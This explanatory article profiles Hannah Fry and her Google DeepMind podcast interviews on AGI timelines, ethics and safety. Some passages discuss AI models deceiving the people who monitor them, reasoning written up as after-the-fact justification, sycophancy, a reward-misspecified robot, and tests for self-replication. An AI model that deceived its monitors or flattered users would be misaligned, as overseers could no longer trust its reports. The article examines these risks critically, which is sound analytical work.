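# Hannah Fry on AGI and AI safety: her Google DeepMind interviews and her own views

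## Who is Hannah Fry, and what did she think about algorithms before the AGI debate?

Hannah Fry (born 1984) is a British mathematician and broadcaster. Since 2019 she has presented Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, which the company commissioned, according to the credits. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of mental tasks people can, though researchers disagree about the exact threshold. Fry asks Hassabis, Legg and their colleagues when AGI will arrive and what could go wrong with it. Much of the second question concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Fry has also covered AI outside the podcast, from her book *Hello World* (2018) to the BBC series *AI Confidential*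 (2026).

Fry studied at University College London (UCL) and took her doctorate there in fluid dynamics, with a thesis on how droplets deform. She achieved her ambition of working in Formula One, at a firm that designed wings for racing cars, but left after a couple of months. On Numberphile's *Delicious Problems* (2018), a podcast interview about her career, she described the job as running simulations overnight and picking the best-looking picture in the morning, which she likened to throwing darts. Her doctoral supervisor, Frank Smith, then found her a research post applying mathematics to human behaviour, and she later became UCL's professor of the mathematics of cities. The Royal Institution's profile *Hannah Fry* lists shopping, transport, urban crime and terrorism among her subjects.

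Fry's broadcasting career began more or less by accident, with a comic talk in a pub about networks of sexual contacts. That led to a TED talk on the mathematics of love, then to BBC documentaries and a long-running radio series with the geneticist Adam Rutherford. She is now Cambridge's first Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics. In 2026 she won the Leelavati Prize, an international award for bringing mathematics to the public (University of Cambridge, *Professor Hannah Fry wins Leelavati Prize*).

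### A model of the London riots

In June 2012 Fry was enthusiastic about using mathematics to model society. In a short TEDx talk at UCL, *Is Life Really That Complex*, she said mathematicians could now write equations for society, much as they do for snooker balls or the weather. She said migrants in Europe collectively behave as if they obeyed a law of gravity, drawn by jobs and wages. She also described how a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had modelled the way burglars return to streets they have already robbed.

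Her own contribution was a mathematical model of how the riots of August 2011 spread through London, which she built with Toby Davies, Alan Wilson and Steven Bishop. Looting and arson had broken out across London and other English cities, and five people died. The journal *Scientific Reports* published the model in February 2013. In the university's press release, *City layout key to predicting riots* (2013), Davies explained that the team did not examine why the riots started, only where they would spread once they had begun.

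The project used a police dataset of all the arrests made in connection with the riots, which included each suspect's home and the place of the offence. UCL's *2011 London riots*, a case study of the project's public impact, describes three stages, each using mathematics borrowed from another field.

The way people join a riot follows the mathematics of epidemics. The idea of rioting passes from person to person, so the more people are already out, the faster others join. If a crowd doubled every hour (an invented figure), police who arrived two hours late would face four times as many people.

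Next, each rioter needs somewhere to go, and here the team used a model of shopping. Most of London's offences clustered around retail centres such as Croydon, Brixton and Clapham Junction. Fry's point was that people like to shop locally but will travel further for a bigger centre, and that rioters seem to do the same. In the textbook version of the retail model, the pull of a centre on someone living at a given distance is

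pull = size^α × e^(−β × distance)

where α sets how much people care about size and β how much they mind the journey. A person's chance of choosing a centre is its pull divided by the combined pull of all the centres. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 per kilometre. A local high street of size 1, one kilometre away, has a pull of 0.67; a centre of size 4, four kilometres away, has a pull of 0.81. Out of a hundred people, about 45 stay local and 55 make the trip.

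The team modelled the police with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. Foxes multiply where rabbits are plentiful, and rabbits decline where foxes are plentiful. With officers in place of foxes and rioters in place of rabbits, the simulation can follow how each group responds to the other. The team could then rerun the riots with more police, or with police who reacted sooner, and compare the results.

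According to UCL, the model reproduced many of the patterns in the data and identified the most susceptible areas. The main lesson for policing was that some places are at higher risk because of where they sit relative to shops and homes, and that commanders should plan for this. The university called the work a proof of concept, which seems right. The researchers built the model from an analysis of the 2011 arrests and then tested it against the 2011 riots, which is much easier than forecasting the next riot. Arrest records also cover only the people police caught, who may differ from those who were there.

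### Berlin

In 2014 Fry was heckled when she presented the riots work at a conference in Berlin, very probably the digital culture festival re:publica. The festival's announcement, *#rp14 speaker*, billed her under the title "I predict a riot!" and promised results that would aid future police deployments. Fry herself gave the account of the talk six years later on a software company's podcast, summarised in DataRobot's *Dr. Hannah Fry on the Value of Mind-Blowing Mathematical Insights* (2020), and called the question session a "bloodbath". By her account, she had shown how data could help the police control a whole city and had ignored what police states had done in Berlin.

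Back in London, she looked at her colleagues' work and saw them ignoring basic ethical problems, just as she had. She traces the origin of *Hello World* to that mistake.

The conversion story is a little too simple, because Fry had already thought about the people in her dataset. Two years before Berlin, she had met youth workers in Brixton and former gang members in Croydon, and had spent a £1,000 prize on a film about the lives of young people in the districts the rioters came from. But she seems not to have thought about what a police force does with a working forecast. A colleague's team had helped her turn the model into a game, which the public played 226 times in 2012. Players placed Lego police cars on a map of London to contain the damage, and didn't have to consider what residents might think of the cars.

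That gap is the central difficulty with predictive policing, the use of statistics to decide where officers go. A forecast built from arrests sends officers to places where officers have made arrests before. They then find more crime there, partly because they are there to find it, and the new arrests go into the next forecast. The suspects in the riots data came largely from the poorest parts of London, with the worst schools and the highest unemployment. The same map could be used to decide where to send police or where to fund youth clubs, and the equations don't determine which.

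### *Hello World*

*Hello World* came out in 2018 and, according to Penguin's page for the book, was shortlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize and the Royal Society's science book prize. Fry later summarized its argument in a conference talk. According to the abstract published by Gartner, a business research firm, people have bad memories and impulsive biases, but data-driven decisions have blind spots too. The talk's question was who should have the final say if both are flawed.

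She answers that the question should be asked about the person and the machine together, not the machine alone. On Numberphile she let the host play a recording she had dictated on a dog walk while drafting the book, in which she works towards this idea. She begins by saying that people judge the reliability of machines poorly, and that they are surprised when a machine errs and then dismiss it. She then decides it would be more interesting to ask how much power to hand over.

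The chapter on justice illustrates this. Human judges are a weak standard because, unlike an algorithm, they don't always give the same answer to the same case. Fry cites an experiment in which 81 British judges decided whether to grant bail to imaginary defendants. They were unanimous on none of the 41 cases, and when a few of the defendants reappeared under new names, most judges failed to match all their own earlier decisions.

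Paul Zilly stole a lawnmower in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in the county jail. In 2013 the judge looked at Zilly's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and remarked that it was about as bad as it could be. He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison, plus three years of supervision. On appeal, the program's designer testified that he never meant it to be used for sentencing. The judge then cut the prison term to eighteen months and said he would probably have given Zilly that sentence if he hadn't had the score.

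Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. The judge gave the score more weight than the recommendation of two lawyers who knew the case. By his own account, he would have exceeded the plea deal anyway, so the score explains six months of the sentence, not the whole second year. Those six months in prison still rested on a score whose workings neither he nor Zilly could inspect.

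COMPAS had a second problem, which Fry also discussed when Worrall (2018) interviewed her for *National Geographic*. The news organisation ProPublica had compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with what they did afterwards. The program had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The makers replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Both sides were right, and Fry explained why to general readers.

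A test that catches 60% of future offenders, and is right 60% of the time when it flags someone, can still treat two groups differently. If 50 of the 100 people in one group reoffend, the test flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so 40% of the 50 harmless people get a bad score. If 25 of the 100 people in the other group reoffend, it flags 25 people, 10 of them wrongly, so only 13% of the 75 harmless people get one. Unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the test is perfect, its flags can't be equally reliable for both groups while it also makes mistakes at the same rates in each. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness to put first, and that isn't a technical choice.

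Fry wants systems designed to allow for mistakes by both people and algorithms. An automated decision should be as easy for those affected to challenge as it was to automate, and where possible, work should be divided according to what people and algorithms each do badly. In medicine, software can search tirelessly for suspicious cells, but Fry told DataRobot that many people carry cancers that would never trouble them, and that a machine that found every one would send huge numbers of women into treatment they did not need. So the software should do the searching, and a doctor should decide which findings matter.

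Reviewers mainly complained that the book was thin. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Hello World* calls it neither comprehensive nor particularly deep, but grants that its few examples make the case for paying attention. The complaint is especially fair on human oversight. Putting a person in charge of the final decision is a poor safeguard if people defer to machines, as Zilly's judge did. A reader might want to know what training, rules or screen layout would have made him pause, but the book moves quickly through medicine, cars, crime and art and has little room for that. Its best answer, which Publishers Weekly's review *Hello World* singles out, is that an algorithm's sophistication matters less than whether the people in charge of it are reliable and trustworthy. Focusing on those people is a better way to approach the problem, but it doesn't solve the problem of deference.

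### Statistics, grass verges and AGI

On 13 December 2018, Fry summed up the year in AI for the magazine *Prospect* in *Beware the perils of artificial intelligence*, which appeared in the January/February 2019 issue. She wrote that AI was "merely a revolution in computational statistics", not a revolution in intelligence, and that statistics always carries a chance of error.

Her main example was facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's software to compare 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and got 28 false matches, about one member in nineteen. She also cited an error rate of up to 98% for a system that British police had used at events such as the Notting Hill Carnival. That rate is the share of alerts that are wrong, and it can be very high even when the software rarely misidentifies a face. If a camera scans a crowd of 100,000 that includes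 ten wanted people, spots all ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it raises about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are wrong. Fry's point was that rarely misidentifying a face is no comfort to the person under arrest.

In the Numberphile interview three days later, Fry made an early remark about AGI. She said machine learning was overtaking the hand-built models she loved, and had recently beaten the classic equations for earthquake aftershocks, which also describe burglaries. Some people thought AGI would one day make such models unnecessary. Fry responded that this was "a long way away", and that a prediction without a mechanism is hard to act on. For example, nobody can address the cause of tonight's burglaries on a certain street without knowing why they will happen.

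The host objected that he didn't know how his car engine worked either. She answered with the example of ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from the 1990s steered by a neural network. She said it had driven thousands of miles without trouble, then swerved dangerously at a bridge, because it had learned to keep the grass verge on one side and the bridge had no grass. Its good performance had hidden that the network was tracking the wrong thing, and a system used to find criminals could fail in the same way. This worry is more specific than anything in the *Prospect* article, and it applies even if AI is more than "merely" statistics. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because people check them less.

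Fry later extended the argument from machines to targets. Her *New Yorker* essay *What Data Can't Do* (2021) opens with Tony Blair's government telling family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Some surgeries met the target by refusing to book anyone further ahead, so patients who wanted an appointment the following week could not get one.

### An oath for mathematicians

*Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*, by Ian Sample in the *Guardian* on 16 August 2019, reported that Fry wanted mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields to swear an equivalent of the doctor's oath. They would commit to thinking hard about the possible uses of their work and pursuing only uses that, at the least, do society no harm.

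The oath was partly about education. Medical students meet ethics from the first day, Fry said, while in mathematics "it's a bolt-on at best". She described technology companies full of very young people, often white and male, straight from mathematics and computing departments where nobody had asked them to consider how other people's lives might differ from theirs. Her own position in Berlin had been similar, though she wasn't at a technology company. That December she gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a British television tradition aimed at young people, and devoted the last of them, *Secrets and lies – How can we all win?* (2019), to the limits of mathematics, including whether there are problems it shouldn't solve.

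Two academics at the University of Adelaide responded to her within the month in The Conversation's *A Hippocratic Oath for data science* (2019). They put basic statistical literacy first, arguing that people who understand bias in data are better able to guard against misuse. This seems to complement her proposal more than compete with it, since a better-informed public would still have had no way to see how COMPAS worked.

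The more damaging objection concerns enforcement. In *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians*, Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021) went through a modern medical oath clause by clause and found that much of it could apply to mathematics as a statement of values. But in medicine the oath only summarises a much larger system of detailed standards, compulsory training and a licence that the profession can take away. Mathematics has almost none of this. Many of its graduates call themselves software engineers or analysts, so it isn't clear who would take the oath. Doctors also know their patients, whereas an algorithm may affect millions of people who never meet its author.

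An oath without the apparatus may attract few signatures. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, got one in 2002, and by 2009 only 75 researchers had signed it.

Müller and colleagues would rather have a code of ethics and ethics teaching built into mathematics degrees, and Fry agrees with them about the teaching. They also borrow a test from negligence law. In 1932 a British judge ruled that a maker of ginger beer owed care to anyone it could reasonably foresee harming, including a woman who had bought nothing from it. By that test, the people neglected in the riots model were the residents of Brixton and Croydon, who had not commissioned it and whose streets would fill with police.

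Even so, both the oath and the code bind individuals. Cathy O'Neil, the data scientist who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, also favours an oath, but she has pointed out that data scientists are not corporations. An employee who has sworn to do no harm can turn down a project, but the employer can give it to someone else.

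## What does she ask Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg about AGI, and what do they answer?

A month after the *Guardian* reported Fry's proposal for an oath, the podcast released her first long interview with Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind. Google DeepMind's notes for the 17 September 2019 episode list his chess, game design and neuroscience, and why AI kept him up at night. He also talked about "root node" problems, his name for scientific problems whose solutions open up many others. Fry reminded him of this six years later.

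In February 2022, DeepMind released *The road to AGI* (2022), a podcast episode in which Fry asked Shane Legg introductory questions about why he thought AGI was possible, when it would come and what it might look like. He told her that ten or twelve years earlier the whole idea had been "lunatic fringe", and colleagues would roll their eyes and walk away. According to the quotations in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. A month later, in DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022), she asked Hassabis much the same questions, and he explained why he was so optimistic.

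By August 2024 chatbots had changed that. In *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, Fry asked about the new models' surprising grasp of concepts and the need for rigorous safety measures. She later recalled his view that people overhyped AI in the short term and underhyped it in the long term.

### Legg's three levels and his test

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, released on 11 December 2025, Fry asked whether current systems showed sparks of AGI. Legg thought they showed "a lot more than sparks" and set out a scale.

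Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is as general as full AGI but far exceeds what humans can reach. Legg admitted that every precise definition of ASI he had tried had significant problems.

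Legg partly blames himself for the confusion over the term. He had suggested "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the name of a field of study. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a thing that nobody had defined. When someone's timeline for AGI is far from his, Legg often finds that they mean something else by the term.

Fry tried some rival definitions on him, among them a cook who can work in an unfamiliar kitchen, a benchmark of 2,500 exam questions, and a system that can turn $100,000 into a million. Legg replied that a trading program might make the million and be unable to do anything else. He proposed a test in two stages:

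1. Give the AI a large battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is known. If it falls short on any of them, it is not AGI.
2. If it passes, give a team of people a month or more to find some mental task that people can typically do and the AI can't. They may look inside the system. If they find one, it fails.

If the team finds no failures, Legg would say that for most practical purposes AGI has arrived. The test is demanding, since brilliance in one area can't make up for a failure in another. Its weakness is the word "typically". The first stage measures what people can do, but the second relies on the team's judgement of it, and the team may tend to remember people at their best. Fry didn't ask who would be on the team. Only the developer can let anyone look inside a commercial model, so the company would have considerable influence over who examined it.

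Fry asked what happens if abilities arrive in the wrong order, for example if a system gets good at chemical engineering before ethics. Legg agreed that this was a reason to measure abilities separately. He said models at the time spoke about 150 languages but were poor at learning over long periods, as a new employee has to. They were also poor at visual reasoning. A model might not account for a blue car being further away than a red one, and it struggled to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram.

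### 2028, and the room above the brain

Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, a forecast The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He had given the same date before, on his blog in 2009, which he pointed Fry to, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

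Fry praised Legg's consistency and asked whether he still held to the date. She didn't ask what would change his mind, which would have been more useful because a 50% forecast is very hard to prove wrong. Legg gave even odds that 2028 would end without AGI, so that outcome wouldn't show his forecast was wrong. His consistency over sixteen years is impressive, but it doesn't yet show that he can forecast AGI accurately.

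She got a fuller argument when she asked whether AGI could do science beyond anything humans had managed, as Einstein did with general relativity. Legg thinks it will, and his case rests on physics. He compared the brain with a large data centre:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
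| Signal frequency | 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

He said human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit, given that much room for improvement in all four at once. He expects machines to surpass people at thinking, just as cranes can lift more than people can and telescopes let us see further than the naked eye.

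The last row overstates the machine's advantage a bit, because data centres are much bigger than heads. A signal takes about five milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain at Legg's speed, and about a microsecond to cross a 300-metre building at the speed of light. The machine's advantage is therefore about 5,000-fold, which is still large but far less than 10 million-fold. A more serious problem is that the table compares physical properties rather than intelligence. It is good evidence that physics doesn't limit intelligence to the human level, but it doesn't show how much intelligence another megawatt would add. Legg seems aware of this, since his forecast that machines will pull ahead "as our understanding of how to build intelligent systems develops" depends on an understanding that physics alone can't provide.

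### A lie that saves a life

Legg said that if competition between companies and countries makes superintelligence impossible to stop, people need to work out how to make it "super ethical". He proposes what he calls system two safety. The name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, instinctive thinking (system one) from slow deliberation (system two).

Legg gives the example of a rule that lying is bad. If dangerous people come looking for someone whose life a lie would save, an agent that only follows the rule gives that person away. One that stops to think can list the possible actions, work out the likely consequences of each, weigh them against its values, and conclude that lying is right in this case.

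Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read how they handled a moral question. Checking this reasoning is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Legg argued that if a model's reasoning were rigorous enough and it understood the ethics its makers wanted it to follow, it could in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its principles more consistently. He also hopes a model's ethics would improve as it became more intelligent.

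The proposal is both that deliberation leads to better decisions and that written deliberation lets people inspect them. The first could be true without the second, since a model might reach its decision in some other way and then write a respectable justification. Legg raised this problem himself, saying that developers have to check that the reasoning reflects what the system is really trying to do, and that tools for looking inside it could help.

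His example also has a problem that neither of them mentioned, which is that the machine decides, for good reasons, to deceive someone. A system that can reason its way to a justified lie can presumably reason its way to an unjustified one, and it might deceive the people monitoring it. A flat rule against lying gives the wrong answer when a lie would protect a hidden victim, but it is much easier to check whether a system follows it.

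Fry had her own doubts, and asked Legg whether a machine that has never experienced the world as a human could truly be grounded in human ethics. Legg replied that there is no single human ethics, and that models have already learned a good deal about how norms differ between cultures. He added that they learned from data people produced, and that future agents would learn by acting in the world, some of them as robots.

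That answers a slightly different question. A robot can learn about physical objects by bumping into them, but Fry had asked about what it feels like to be a person, and whether ethics can do without that experience. Legg may think it can, since he treats ethics largely as a matter of reasoning, but he didn't defend that view, and Fry didn't press him.

Fry then raised a better objection, that saving as many lives as possible works quite well as a rule for driverless cars but not in medicine, where nobody may sacrifice one healthy patient to save five others. She asked Legg how he would make sure that the AI reasoned in the right direction. He answered that nothing is 100% reliable, and that a surgeon who promises a perfectly safe operation isn't telling the truth. He said developers should therefore test systems before release, monitor them afterwards, and withdraw them if they fail too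 often.

This is sensible advice about accidents, but Fry's example was about a deliberate choice. A surgeon who believes in harvesting organs from healthy patients will do harm every time the case comes up, and practice won't help as it might help a surgeon with a 1% complication rate. Legg had part of a reply in his own example of the lie, where deliberation shows that a simple rule doesn't fit. But he never said who would have to decide which considerations count for more in a hospital than on a road.

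Fry did follow up by asking whether the company delays releasing systems until it is confident in them. Legg said the company tests whether people can trick a model into helping with bioweapons or hacking, and might not release a model that does badly. Fry asked for examples of the tests but didn't ask for an example of a model that had failed them.

### March 2020

Towards the end, Fry compared the present to March 2020, when experts were warning about a pandemic and everyone else was still in the pub. "It does feel a bit like that," Legg said. He thought people were right to ignore most predictions of enormous change, because most don't come true, but that sometimes the fundamentals do support them.

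She had been using the comparison for more than a year. In July 2024, she told the Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, in its *Interview with Professor Hannah Fry* that the moment was like March 2020, when people who understood epidemiology were stocking up on tins and toilet roll. She used it then to argue that organisations slow to adopt AI would fall behind, and later, with Legg, to warn about AGI.

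The comparison with March 2020 gets some of its authority from epidemiology, where experts had case counts and a doubling time. Fry's model of the London riots used the same mathematics, and it worked because the rioters could be counted. AGI has no agreed quantity that doubles on the way to a known threshold, and Legg himself described the remaining work as a long tail of separate weaknesses.

When Fry asked Legg to say what people hadn't known in March 2020, he said he didn't expect massive disruption in the next few years. He expected AI to take on more paid work, unevenly, so that a company that once needed 100 software engineers might need 20. Fry immediately raised the other 80, and the graduates already struggling to find a first job. Legg said plumbers would be safe for a while, but anyone who can do their whole job over the internet on a laptop should expect AI to be able to do some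 of it. "That leaves a lot of people though, doesn't it?" she said. He replied that people in law, medicine, economics and every other university subject needed to start taking AGI seriously. Fry questioned him more persistently on this than on anything else in the interview, and he more or less conceded that he had no plan for the 80.

In her closing remarks, after Legg had finished, Fry told listeners that they were standing on the bend of the curve and that AGI was no longer "a distant thought experiment". Mathematically, an exponential curve has no bend. It has the same shape everywhere, and the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. She also said that Legg thinks the public understands all this better than the experts. He meant specialists in other fields who can't believe a machine will affect their own, but a listener could easily have thought he meant AI researchers. The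 claim also seems at odds with March 2020, when the experts were right about Covid and people were still going to the pub.

### Hassabis and the race

Google DeepMind released Fry's interview with Hassabis five days later. She brought up his remark elsewhere that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and produced more things like AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She asked whether the world had lost something by not taking the slower route.

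Hassabis said the field had "lost and gained something." He had originally planned to approach AGI in careful steps, analysing each system and its safety, and to release scientific tools along the way. But the popularity of chatbots created a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and even countries, which he said makes rigorous science harder. In return, the field has far more money, and the public can try AI that is only a few months behind the frontier. He thought his company was getting the balance right. Fry then asked whether progress was slowing, so he didn't say which of the careful steps the race had shortened.

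Her questions about hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence, were sharper. She asked why Gemini, Google's chatbot, couldn't attach a confidence score to its answers, as AlphaFold does to its predictions. Hassabis agreed that it should, and said that models still sometimes answer when they should decline. Fry pointed out that a language model must already calculate a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word). Hassabis said it does, but that these probabilities don't measure confidence in the whole statement. For example, a model asked when an obscure composer was born may calculate that a year almost certainly comes next, but have little basis for choosing which year. He thought models would have to review their answers before giving them.

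Later in the interview she asked about people who talk to chatbots for so long that they radicalise themselves, and how a company could put users at the centre of their own universe without creating "echo chambers of one". Hassabis acknowledged the harm done by sycophantic systems, which tell users what they want to hear. He said Google had given Gemini 3 a warm but scientific personality, so that it would push back in a friendly way if someone claimed the Earth was flat. Users could adjust its style, but the core personality would stay the same.

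Flat Earth claims are an easy case because they contradict established facts. Someone spiralling over hundreds of hours of conversation is more likely to be talking about their family or their own importance, which a chatbot can't check against a textbook. Hassabis gave no figures on how Gemini behaves in long conversations, and Fry didn't ask for any.

Fry asked Hassabis what would happen if there was an AI bubble and it burst. He thought parts of the industry probably were in one, such as start-ups raising money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars before they had got going. But he said Google would come out strong either way, because it has its own chips and profitable products to put AI into. Fry's question was broader than that, but his answer addressed shareholders' concerns, and other people's jobs and pensions didn't come up.

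Hassabis told Fry he was worried by how little international cooperation there was, because even his own timeline of five to ten years for AGI left little time to build institutions. Fry asked whether it would take an incident to make everyone pay attention, and he said he hoped not. He said most leading laboratories were fairly responsible, and that businesses renting AI agents would want to know the agents' limits, so "cowboy operations" wouldn't get the work. Rogue states or groups might still cause harm, he said, and he hoped any such incident would be medium-sized and serve as a warning.

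Commercial pressure of this kind is real, but it mostly protects the customer. A company will refuse an agent that corrupts its data, but it has much less reason to refuse one that works perfectly and endangers other people. Half an hour earlier, Hassabis had also blamed commercial competition for making careful science harder, and he later called it probably the most ferocious there has ever been. Fry could have compared the two claims, but instead she asked whether there was anything humans could do that machines never would.

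He guessed there wasn't, because nobody had found anything in the universe that a computer couldn't in principle calculate. Fry replied, "So far." She asked whether that included the warmth of the studio lights and the feel of the desk. He thought it did, since all of it reaches the brain as information, but he called this a working assumption that physics might disprove.

In StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025), a transcript of the episode, Fry tells Hassabis what Legg had said about work and wages after AGI and asks for his view. Hassabis suggests that universal basic income might be part of the answer, and expects a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Fry doesn't raise Legg's dates for AGI with him. The two men's dates may be closer than they sound. Hassabis's AGI has to be consistent across the board and able to keep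 learning, and his estimate of five to ten years from December 2025 gives 2030 to 2035. If Legg's minimal AGI came in 2028, his full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Legg's date is still two years away, and Google has since measured one of the weaknesses he described. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Random errors alone would produce much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time.

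Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models longer to reason reduced them much less than it reduced errors with text. So Legg identified the right weakness, and a year later it is smaller but still there. By his rule that a single failure disqualifies a model, these models aren't minimal AGI. But people also miscount mugs, and a fair application of his test would require the models to match what typical people score under the same conditions.

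The order of Legg's levels looks more doubtful. He expected AI to reach typical human abilities first and extraordinary ones some years later. But Kelly and colleagues, in the same paper that reports the trouble with mugs, cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Legg told Fry that progress would be uneven and that mathematics would run ahead, but a gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI is harder to picture when AI already has some extraordinary abilities and still lacks some typical ones.

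Hassabis now sounds more confident that AGI is near. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reported him as saying that it was "close at hand", which could mean 2030, the near end of his earlier range, or something sooner. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, in a reorganisation that followed delayed models and several prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fry hasn't interviewed him about this on the podcast. The episode list on Moon.fm (2026) shows no interview with him or Legg between December 2025 and 24 November 2026, though in November she spoke to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the company.

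## How does the podcast treat safety and ethics, and does it matter that DeepMind commissions it?

Most of Fry's guests, including Hassabis, Legg and Kavukcuoglu, work for Google DeepMind, which commissions the podcast. The credits list the company's Emma Yousif as both commissioner and producer, so Google DeepMind also helps make the programme. It holds the copyright too, according to the podcast's Apple Podcasts page. In the blurb there, the company promises "No hype. No spin" straight after a sentence about the "extraordinary ways AI is transforming our world". The blurb also included the question "Is AI overhyped?" until at least April 2025, but the company has since removed it. Hassabis was more open about the purpose on DeepMind's page for the early series, where he said he wanted to teach people about AI and convey "just how exhilarating an endeavour it is".

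### From documentary to interview

The 2019 and 2022 series were documentaries. Fry toured the laboratories and played the video game StarCraft II with a researcher, and the producers usually combined several interviews into an episode of about half an hour. For the 2022 series they recorded more than 30 interviews over six months, according to Google DeepMind's show notes. A few interviewees came from outside DeepMind, such as an eye consultant at Moorfields hospital and two people from a charity that develops drugs for neglected diseases. But they worked with DeepMind or had a use for its tools, and weren't there as critics.

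Critics tended to appear in the podcast's reading list rather than its interviews. All four interviewees in the 2019 episode on ethics, *AI for everyone*, worked for DeepMind. The producers recommended ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, Joy Buolamwini's spoken-word piece about systems that fail to recognise prominent black women, and Fry's own *Hello World*.

Since August 2024, Fry has mostly talked to one or two people for 40 to 55 minutes. Listeners can follow a whole argument and hear where the guest hesitates. But in a long interview with an employee, only Fry can challenge what the guest says, whereas a documentary editor can follow a researcher's claim with someone who disagrees.

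The episode lists from Google DeepMind and Moon.fm give 53 episodes up to 24 November 2026, leaving out trailers. Sorted by main subject, which is sometimes debatable, they come out like this:

| | Science, products and robotics | AGI and the nature of minds | Safety, ethics, security and regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
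| 2025 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 2026 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 34 | 9 | 10 | 53 |

Episodes on AlphaFold and other science, Gemini, agents, robots and similar work make up just under two-thirds of the podcast. Risk comes up in them, usually as one topic among several. The 2019 episode on practical applications covered obstacles to using AI safely and fairly, and the 2022 episode on language models covered their ethical problems. In the 2022 robotics episode, Fry looked into why so many robot demonstrations are faked. DeepMind describes the episodes on AlphaFold and weather forecasting as stories of scientific progress and doesn't mention danger.

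### Anca Dragan on existential threats

In Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (28 August 2024), Fry talked to Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at the company. They discussed whether AI can work for everyone, how to prevent existential threats, and why alignment is so important.

Dragan's earlier robotics research gives a good answer to the question about alignment. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), she and her co-authors imagined a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a target and penalises it for crossing grass. The designer never mentions lava because there is none where the robot trains. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive straight through lava if it encounters some elsewhere. Dragan and her colleagues had the robot treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original setting, so it stays cautious about anything the designer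 hadn't considered.

On existential threats, the show notes point listeners to two documents the company published earlier that year. The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The company periodically tests how close its models are to these levels. If a model reaches one, the company is supposed to guard it more tightly against theft or restrict its release. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* describes early tests of this kind on Gemini 1.0, including tests of persuasion, hacking and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. The researchers found no strong dangerous abilities but flagged early warning signs.

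This gives the staff something definite to check, but the company chooses the levels, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results. Two months before the Dragan episode, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib criticised what was apparently the same DeepMind paper on a rival podcast, in Bender and Hanna's *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024). They called it bad science that a big company had posted online to dodge peer review. Bender would have made a good second guest on the Dragan episode. The point about peer review is fair, though it's a reason to improve the tests rather than stop them.

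### Iason Gabriel on a billion assistants

Iason Gabriel taught moral and political philosophy at Oxford before he joined DeepMind's ethics team. He and his co-authors spent almost two years on a paper about AI assistants, asking what society would be like with "a million or a billion agents in the world". Fry interviewed him about it in Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2024), and Google published an edited transcript as *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025).

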